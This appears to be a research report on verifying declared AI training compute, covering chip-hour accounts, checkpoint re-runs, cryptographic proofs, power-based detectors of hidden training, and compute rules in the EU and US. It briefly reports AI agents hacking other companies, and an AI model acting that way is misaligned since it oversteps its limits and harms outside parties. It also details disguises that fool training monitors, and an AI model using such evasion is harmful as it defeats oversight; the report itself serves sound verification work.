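One approach is to assume that declared work ran efficiently. The auditor first verifies how many operations the declared run required, then works out how many chip-hours a good team would have needed. In the example, declared training used 1.7 × 10^26 operations over 120 million chip-hours. At 50 percent utilization, 96 million chip-hours would have been enough. The auditor would treat the other 24 million as unexplained, since at 40 percent utilization they could support another run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

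An honest developer whose software really ran at 40 percent would face the same suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed rate on what similar systems achieve in practice, and perhaps helping the developer reach it. Such help would be unusual from an inspector, but it would also save the developer money. The rule resembles the zero allowance for shrinkage at grain elevators, but that allowance only costs a grain company money, while this rule could make an inefficient AI developer appear to be cheating.

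An auditor could also estimate operations from electricity use, by measuring the energy the chips consume and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That ratio varies with the number format, the amount of data the chip moves, its temperature and its speed. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, and they know of no simple way to deduce its rate of computation, even from physical measurements. Because chips may repeat calculations, the auditor would also have to limit how many physical operations a developer could claim for each one that counts.

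The remaining option is to compare patterns of power use or data traffic. The auditor would run the declared program on similar chips under its own control, record the pattern, and accept only the data center hours that match. This avoids converting watts into operations. However, a developer might be able to finish the work in less time while producing the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to assess how feasible that would be.

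All three depend on first verifying the declared work, so they complete the account but can't replace an inspection of the run.

### How computation differs from wheat

A data center can't store unused computation, so it has no stock to measure at the end of the year. Wheat that a terminal doesn't ship in March is still there in April, but an accelerator that stands idle in March can't save that month's operations for later. If nobody kept an account during the period, a stock check afterward can't replace it.

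The best reply is to count the chips, which can be tracked like wheat. An inspector can compare the chips on site with the opening count, deliveries and removals. The count also sets a firm limit on computation, so the 100,000 chips in the example can't perform more than 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, whatever total is recorded. This limit is loose, at 2.5 times the figure for 40 percent utilization, but it requires no access to the developer's models. A developer also can't store unused capacity in quiet months for a large run later, which helps the inspector a little.

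A developer may replace individual chips even if the total number stays the same. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions to Llama's training in 54 days. If a developer replaces many such chips, the inspector has to track the replacements, just as the Canadian Grain Commission once had to track every train between weigh-overs.

Unlike a cargo of grain, computation can't be measured again once it is finished. The size of the trained model doesn't show how long it was trained. Llama 3.1 405B would have 405 billion parameters whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens or 15.6 trillion.

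Developers do keep records for their own purposes. Meta's engineers saved copies of the model during training so they could restart after a failure, and their tools recorded every communication between chips. But those communication records went into a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest entries, because the engineers needed them to find recent faults. An auditor would need a rule requiring developers to keep selected records, as the Commission keeps grain samples for at least six months. Experiments are needed to test whether such records can prove what happened.

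A model's test results provide a rougher check on declared compute. They tend to improve predictably with training compute, so Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the amount declared. Better data or methods could also explain such results, so they are grounds for asking questions but don't establish how much compute the developer used.

Chips can also switch from inference to training within the same building. Recording 10 million chip-hours of secret training as inference would leave the table's total unchanged. A weigh-over could catch a similar switch between grades of wheat because the wheat was still in the bins, but last month's inference no longer exists to be checked.

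Power data is the most promising way to tell training from inference. In large training runs, thousands of chips work in step and pause together to exchange results or save the model. Willison quotes Meta as saying that this can instantly change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts. Ordinary inference serves many separate requests, so its power use should usually be smoother. In the same passage, Meta reports that Llama's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because of midday heat, so an auditor would have to allow for the weather.

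Reinforcement learning weakens this reply because chips perform inference when a model generates attempts for its own training, and their power pattern may look much like that of serving customers. For AlphaGo Zero, more than 99 percent of the operations in the example above went into choosing moves. If an account recorded those operations as inference, its training total would omit nearly all the compute that produced the system. The auditor would have to find out where the outputs went, and customers' bills might show that better than a power meter.

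A developer can also divide a run between several sites, each of which could then report a run below the threshold. When Meta trained Llama, it usually put the chips that needed the fastest connections in the same server, while groups that exchanged results less urgently could communicate over slower links. Although Meta did this within one cluster, it suggests why distance makes dividing a run harder but not impossible.

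An exporter can divide a cargo between two terminals too, and the buyer adds up the weights on the certificates. The same method would work for compute if each site's account listed the model and the number of operations, and if one auditor saw all the accounts. The threshold would then apply to the model rather than to each building. The method fails when one of the sites is unknown, or when different companies own the sites and their auditors don't share records. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer with enough reason to evade oversight might divide its work between cloud providers.

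Finally, anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them. At 16 bits each, Llama 3.1 405B's parameters take up 810 gigabytes, and a single 400-gigabit-per-second link between chips in Meta's cluster could transfer them in about 16 seconds. Because a developer can send out a model and still have it, unlike an elevator operator who ships wheat, measuring what leaves a data center is a poor way to find out what happened inside.

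The account has to rely on inputs instead, mainly chip use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that builds on an existing model's parameters must still count the compute that produced them. A register of digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a model's parameters, could help an auditor recognize an exact copy, but even slight further training would change the code.

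### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A tonne of wheat and a computing operation are both fixed units, but 10^25 operations produce a better model as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B would then need only about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP by mid-2026, which is below the European threshold.

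The price of compute has also fallen. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and that the price falls by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3.8 million two years later. Regulators would therefore need to adjust a dollar threshold as well, and they would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

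Meanwhile, the largest runs have grown. If training compute doubles every six months, as the UN brief describes, they become 16 times larger in two years. A fixed threshold then covers more and more models near the frontier, including some that are no longer remarkable. It misses newer models that have the abilities that first caused concern but were trained with less compute. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone asks a question, and the training total doesn't include that compute.

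Erben and colleagues conclude that the right adjustment depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator that wants to catch every model with a certain ability should lower the threshold as methods improve. One that can examine only the 10 or 20 most advanced models should raise it as the largest runs grow. They prefer the second approach and suggest either reviewing the threshold twice a year or setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run.

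Grain regulators already use a changing standard of this kind, the export standard sample, and graders know which sample applies to the crop year. A compute threshold could also change on a fixed date, so developers would know the limit before committing their chips. But if the threshold depended on the largest declared run, one company's exaggerated declaration would raise the limit for all the others.

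The threshold also determines how closely an auditor has to balance a data center's account. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 increases the remainder that the auditor can tolerate at the 100,000-chip site from 3.2 to 32 percent. At a site with a million similar chips, the auditor can tolerate only 3.2 percent under the higher threshold.

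## Designs and experiments for checking a declared training run

An account of a data center's chip-hours needs a reliable figure for declared training, and so far the developer supplies it. A verifier who doubts the figure can't easily repeat the whole run, because that would take about as much compute as the original. The verifier could repeat a small part, provided the developer could no longer change the evidence by the time it learned which part would be repeated. Similarly, a farmer and an elevator operator set aside a grain sample before anyone disputes the grade.

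### Snapshots and transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a design that much of the later work cites. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Firmware, the software built into each accelerator, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the model parameters in its memory. It would calculate a hash of the copy, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data. The developer would keep the copy, and the firmware would save the hash in storage that only the firmware can write to, or send it to a server the verifier trusts.

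A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of it. To explain the fragment, the developer must supply a transcript of the run: the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The verifier chooses several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the results with the developer's. The training described in the transcript must also produce the fragment in the snapshot.

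With a genuine transcript, a verifier could answer most of a regulator's questions by counting the training steps and calculating the compute, examining the data, and testing the resulting model.

The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip. Take the earlier example of a data center with 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, and suppose the rule forbids runs of more than 10^25 FLOP. About 3,900 chips running at their peak rate could perform 10^25 operations in 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those 3,900 would have at least one by the end. A chip drawn at random from the whole site then has a 3.7 percent chance of holding evidence of the run. For a 90 percent chance of finding some, the verifier must inspect *n* chips, where:

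*1 − (1 − 0.037)^n ≥ 0.9*

That comes to about 62 chips a month. At a more realistic utilization of 40 percent, the run would occupy more of the site, so about 24 inspections would be enough. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10^25 operations could belong to a run that stayed within the limit.

The design needs chips with secure firmware, but Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary features. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to check, because a developer can commit in advance to a fixed set of training data but not to attempts the model has yet to make. The largest gap in the transcript check was that nobody had a proven way to make a false transcript too expensive to construct, a problem Shavit left to later research.

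### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues also consider evidence from outside the chip. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could, in principle, check both declared and undeclared uses on its own.

| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; older chips may need replacing |
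| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, to compare with declared work | Needs new sensors and probably separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
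| National intelligence | Information from spying and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

The layers are most useful if they fail for different reasons. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But network taps and physical sensors may both need the same kind of trusted computers to analyse their data, so a fault in those computers could disable both layers. Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent" and expect a determined government could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, though no one knows how well they would work.

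The most detailed of these designs for equipment that could go into existing data centers is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The draft separates collecting evidence from examining it. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic between machines and calculate hashes of it. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the developer stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer must bring the matching records into an isolated computing facility. Computers there repeat the work and release a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

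The draft sets a cost target of less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent, and an installation time of weeks or months. These are design requirements, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

Cankaya argues that total training FLOP reveals too little about compliance with rules on how people use AI, such as a ban on AI-assisted fraud. The proposed system would therefore gather enough evidence to identify every pass through every model. This seems excessive for a rule that concerns only training compute, because the evidence would include customers' conversations. A narrower system could discard most inference records once it had established that they were inference.

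Any such system also has to deal with innocent mismatches. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and the hash of the altered data will look nothing like the original hash. The Canadian Grain Commission accepts small differences in dockage for a similar reason, but a hash either matches or doesn't. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on further disclosures, in stages, that would determine whether a mismatch came from error or cheating. Without such a procedure, a dishonest developer could blame the equipment, and an honest one might have no way to clear itself.

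### Re-running part of the work

Several systems published in 2026 turn the transcript idea into a working procedure. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific claims about trained models, the developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint of the model at the start and end of each. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to all of that epoch's checkpoints. The verifier then uses a random number generated after the hash is published to choose segments, and reruns them. The developer can then delete the other checkpoints, so it never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints and those for the segments already chosen.

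That saving matters for large models, since a hundred copies of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters need 81 terabytes, before counting other data required to restart training. *OVIG* (2026) describes a simpler approach. A company that trains a model for someone else keeps regularly spaced checkpoints for the whole run and commits to them at the end. A committee then repeats the training in a sample of the intervals between checkpoints. This requires the training task to be public, which would rule out the procedure for most commercial models.

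*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) provides the best measurements of how much time and memory these checks add to training. Its system fingerprints the model at every update by combining the parameters in a fixed way, so that a different model with the same fingerprint would be hard to produce. It adds the fingerprint and a hash of the training data to a signed chain of records, and it repeats a random 1 percent of updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. The largest test used a model of 2.02 billion parameters on two H100 chips. Training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory.

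If the same percentage applied to Llama 3.1 405B, the checks would add about 5.9 million chip-hours to a run of 30.84 million. The percentage could be quite different at that scale, since Llama had 200 times as many parameters as the model Liu and Sharma tested and trained on up to 16,384 chips. They measured the overhead across 100 million tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the simple formula. Llama's training used roughly 30 million times as much compute.

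The system detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace training data in amounts that earlier research had found large enough to affect a model. It therefore verifies the data and the model's identity directly. It can also support a compute figure, since the verifier can multiply the number of updates by the work in each, but the experiments did not test a false declaration of compute.

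Checking a random 1 percent of updates works well when many are false. The chance of missing every false update is 0.99 raised to the number of false updates, which is about 37 percent for 100 and less than 1 percent for 500. A single false update would usually escape detection, and even one gap in a compute record could be important. A verifier would therefore want to measure how much the model changed in every segment and rerun any with unusually large changes, as well as the randomly chosen ones.

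The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume that the developer can't alter it or imitate its output. That assumption may be reasonable for a public ranking of research models, which is one of the system's intended uses, but a government that suspected another government would probably want better protection.

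Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because a computer rounds after each addition, so 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 can give answers that differ in the last digit. Different kinds of chip split the same sum in different ways, and over a long run the tiny differences grow until the two models are visibly different. A verifier can allow for this by accepting approximate matches, but a dishonest developer could then make small changes without being detected.

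*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences. The developer performs each calculation with more digits than the model needs and then rounds the result. Two chips usually round to the same value, but occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method gave identical results on three kinds of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Llama 3.1 405B is about 3,500 times the size of that language model.

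In that scheme, an auditor called in by a suspicious client repeats the whole run. If the auditor's final hash differs from the developer's, they compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. Among a million checkpoints, they would find the first disputed one in about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the segment of training that ends at that checkpoint, rather like the chief grain inspector examining a single kilogram. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, so this would be an expensive way to check a frontier run.

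Using the same kind of chip for both runs is easier. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that forcing identical results on eight H100s slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. The slowdown can be much greater for some ways of dividing a model between chips.

Researchers showed that proofs of training could be forged under some early schemes. Later designs have required the developer to commit to its records before the verifier draws a sample, removed the need for approximate matches, and recorded every update instead of occasional checkpoints. These changes make a false record harder to prepare, but a re-run checks only the run that the developer declared.

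### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The statement could be that a particular model produced an answer, that a training step followed the declared procedure, or that the finished model has some property. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classifies existing systems roughly by which of these they prove, and the distinction matters a great deal for checking compute.

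The fastest recent results concern the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the model is already fixed, the developer can't adjust it to suit the test. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations on texts of 512 tokens.

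The time the method takes doesn't depend on how long the model trained. This makes it practical, but it also means the method can't verify training compute, so it is closer to grading a cargo than to weighing it.

Proving the training steps themselves takes far longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small add-on to the model. At that rate, a million steps would take nearly eight years to prove one after another. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training could multiply its cost by about 500,000.

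In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed to avoid most of this work by proving only samples of the computation. The developer would commit to its data, starting parameters and procedure, publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and let an outside device record hashes of the network traffic. When the auditor selected a step, the developer would repeat it on ordinary chips and produce a proof for randomly chosen numbers within it. If an error affected at least 1 percent of the numbers in a step, the chance that a sample of 4,605 would miss it is at most about 1 in 10^20.

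This design deals most directly with the amount of compute. Each proof would carry a running total of FLOP, calculated from the declared procedure. The developer would commit to a maximum at the start, and the proof would fail if the total exceeded it. A regulator could enforce a threshold this way without learning the model's design.

Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the parameters, for a model with at least a million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 400,000 times as many. The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over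 several data centers, so it would not cover much of the training that regulators now care about.

The 36-month estimate looks optimistic, because a failure on the backward pass would force a redesign. Still, the proposal requires proving only a few thousand numbers from each sampled step, which may be feasible even though proving every operation in a frontier run seems out of reach.

### Telling training from other work

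A verifier can check a declaration with less effort if it only needs to know what kind of work a chip is doing. In the earlier account of a data center, recording 10 million chip-hours of training as inference left the total unchanged. Four studies since June 2026 have tested whether electrical measurements could reveal such an entry.

In the newest experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 chip. A program learned the chip's normal current patterns when it was idle and when it was running the declared work, inference on a model with 168 million parameters, and then flagged anything unfamiliar. Without any examples of forbidden training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. In a day of continuous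 monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is low for one chip, but it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. The true rate for busy chips is also uncertain, because the chip ran inference for less than half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. Because a large run needs thousands of chips, a verifier could wait for many of them to raise alarms at once, but the experiment had only one chip and could not test this.

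The weak point was the recording of declared work. When it left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle periods, so the mistake was obvious. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any false alarms, so the verifier had no warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and occasionally run known training to see whether the alarm sounds, much as an inspector tests a scale with a known weight. The test training has to resemble the training the verifier fears, because a damaged monitor may still detect obvious training but miss training that is better disguised.

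A meter for the whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham searched power data for the rhythm of chips training in step, which repeats about once a second. Its frequency drifts, so their program tracks it over time. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. A meter that takes two readings a second would be fast enough.

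The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 percent of runs. In small tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. A developer willing to use that much extra compute could still evade the meter some of the time, but would need more chips.

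All the power data in that study came from a simulation. Real buildings have cooling equipment, batteries and power supplies that could blur the signal, and other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. The results justify trying a meter on a real data center, but they don't yet show how well it would work there.

The other two studies used labelled examples to teach a program to recognize training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe on one H200, with 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. The program correctly classified 97 percent of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, even for models it had not seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity. The tests covered nine kinds of chip,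 with up to eight chips working together, and training runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The program was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training.

Both programs did worse against disguises they had not learned. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases that Rahman and Tajdari tried. Gargiulo and Kulp's program detected the hardest disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may not help with others. Kimpson's newer experiment did not include their hardest disguise. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would be a drawback for a developer using them.

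The chips' own readings need no new equipment, but they come through software the operator controls. They would therefore suit a cloud company checking its customers better than a government checking that company. An outside probe does not rely on the operator's software, but someone has to install and guard the probe.

None of the four methods measures how many operations a chip performed. However, Kimpson reports from related work that power readings set a much tighter limit on hidden compute when the verifier can also re-run the declared work. Using both may therefore be more useful than using either alone.

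Network traffic could identify work more precisely than power use can, because it contains the numbers that chips exchange. Baker and colleagues list analyzing this traffic as an open problem, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still need a reliable way to match the data on the cable to the calculation that produced it.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could become harder to tell apart as they converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, as in the AlphaGo Zero example.

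### Keeping the model secret

At $300 a tonne, a kilogram of wheat is worth 30 cents, so an elevator loses almost nothing by handing over a sample. But anyone who copies a checkpoint from late in a training run has something close to the developer's finished model, and the training data may also contain private or valuable material.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. It later loads the files themselves into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments of training and reports whether they passed. For Llama 3.1 405B, repeating 1 percent of the run would take about 308,000 chip-hours, or 13 days on 1,000 similar chips. The developer and the verifier must both trust the cluster.

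Rival governments might not trust any chip that the other side could have altered. Cankaya therefore proposes that they use separate computers from different suppliers and compare the results. The developer receives a copy of everything the network devices send out, so it can check that they send only the agreed hashes. Guards and cameras protect the equipment, because seals alone may not stop a government with enough time and money.

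A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to bring secret files to a shared building, but it can still reveal some information about the model. Liang and colleagues' method keeps the parameters secret but requires the developer to disclose the model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would hide most of the architecture too, so outsiders could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

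Power measurements could also reveal confidential details of a model, even though they contain no files. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of models. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second could therefore collect more than a verifier is entitled to know. Gargiulo and Kulp's own program worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a verifier could agree to a slower probe and lose little.

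## Compute reporting rules in force and the problem of unknown hardware

European and American laws on training compute start from the developer's own count. They don't require any of the power probes, re-runs or network taps that researchers have been testing. The American state laws require only safety documents once the count passes a threshold, not the count itself. If a developer leaves out a run, or trains on chips that no regulator has listed, an inspector has no declaration to check.

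### What the European Commission can ask for

Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the training has passed or will pass this threshold. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also, on its own initiative, classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

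A developer that estimates its training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the AI Act's notification threshold and does not have to send a notice. However, the Act requires developers of these smaller general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and to provide the documents on request. Many open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this requirement.

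The European Commission could use the energy figure to roughly check the declared compute. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity for its chips. With that much energy, H100s drawing their full 700 watts at 40 percent utilization could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, five times the declared total. The developer might have a good explanation, such as failed runs, but the Commission would have a reason to ask for one. As with the two counts of training compute, a developer could evade the check by adjusting the energy and compute figures together.

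Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the $18,000 the Canada Grain Act sets for a corporation that knowingly states a false weight.

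The European Commission's power to investigate is weaker than its power to punish. For an evaluation, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, but a finished model gives only a rough indication of the compute that went into it. The AI Act's article on these evaluations doesn't mention entering a data center or reading its meters. The 30 percent margin on estimates would also make it hard to prove that a developer near the threshold had given a false figure.

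There is no public record of the European Commission checking a declared compute figure against chip logs, electricity bills or a rerun of part of the training, though it may have asked for such evidence privately. The publicly known enforcement concerns safety incidents, as the title of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) indicates. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this testing. In early December, a Reuters story carried in Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that both companies were likely to face EU investigations.

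Private analysts sometimes test whether a company's public claims are plausible. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* considers whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a 1-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, as it claims. The training time would depend on details that the headline figures leave out. If each chip sustained 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 a day. Training a mixture-of-experts model that used 50 billion parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens would then take about five days, while training a dense model on the same data would take about three months. Both durations are possible, so an analyst could find the claim plausible and still not know the training compute to within a factor of 20.

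### American rules since 2023

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Developers had to notify the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. The reports covered their security measures and the results of their safety tests.

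The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. That threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100 chips in one networked data center at the chip's 16-bit peak rate, or about 51,000 at its 8-bit peak. Unlike a list of models, a list of clusters could have revealed a data center whose owner had declared no large training run.

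In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal law appears to have replaced the reporting requirement since. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren was still promising to fight for limits on AI development in the next Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

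California kept the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. As enacted, the law doesn't require any developer to state how much compute it used.

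A developer in California that undercounts its compute may never report a false number. It just doesn't publish the documents SB 53 requires, and someone else has to notice that it should have. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the larger developers. At the price Erben and colleagues estimate, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about 1.4 percent of the cost of a run at the threshold.

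New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in early 2026 to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which puts both states' laws at some political risk.

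The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles, one of which is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks. The announcement doesn't mention compute or who would appoint the experts. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

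| Rule | Who declares, and to whom | Evidence required | Maximum cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, to the European Commission | Notice with supporting information; technical documents on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and holders of large clusters, to the Department of Commerce | Reports on training, security and tests; location and power of clusters | Up to five years in prison under the general law on lying to federal agencies |
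| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, to the public and the emergency services office | Safety documents and incident reports; no compute figure | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers above 10^26 FLOP, to the public and the new state office | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
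| British proposal | Not settled | Checks by independent experts on risk management | Not settled |

Of the current rules, only the European law lets a regulator readily demand the compute figure. None of them requires a full account of a data center's chips, so a regulator could have a truthful declaration for every model it knew about and still not know what most of the hardware was doing.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

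The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives it a reason to track them. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

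In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to export offences. The department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If all of them had reached a single data center, they could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at the H100's 16-bit rate and 40 percent utilization. One smuggling network could therefore supply enough hardware for a training run above the European threshold, though a run of 10^26 operations would take those chips about 18 months.

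In a case brought in March 2026, prosecutors alleged that a group diverting servers to China had set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive people who came to check on the real ones. An inspector who only counts boxes could pass a warehouse like that. Wheat is harder to fake because the visit to measure its quantity usually includes taking a sample. The equivalent for chips would be to switch some on and run a calculation on them.

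According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang could not, or would not, tell senators how many chips had reached China. Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore company became its owner. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Sellers could supply it without an export licence because on paper it was based in Singapore. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and said Nvidia was still investigating.

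A public register of chip owners might have listed Megaspeed correctly as a Singapore company without showing who controlled it. The Canada Grain Act deals with a similar problem by barring commissioners from holding grain interests "directly or indirectly". For chip buyers, a regulator would need to know who provided the money and who used the computers.

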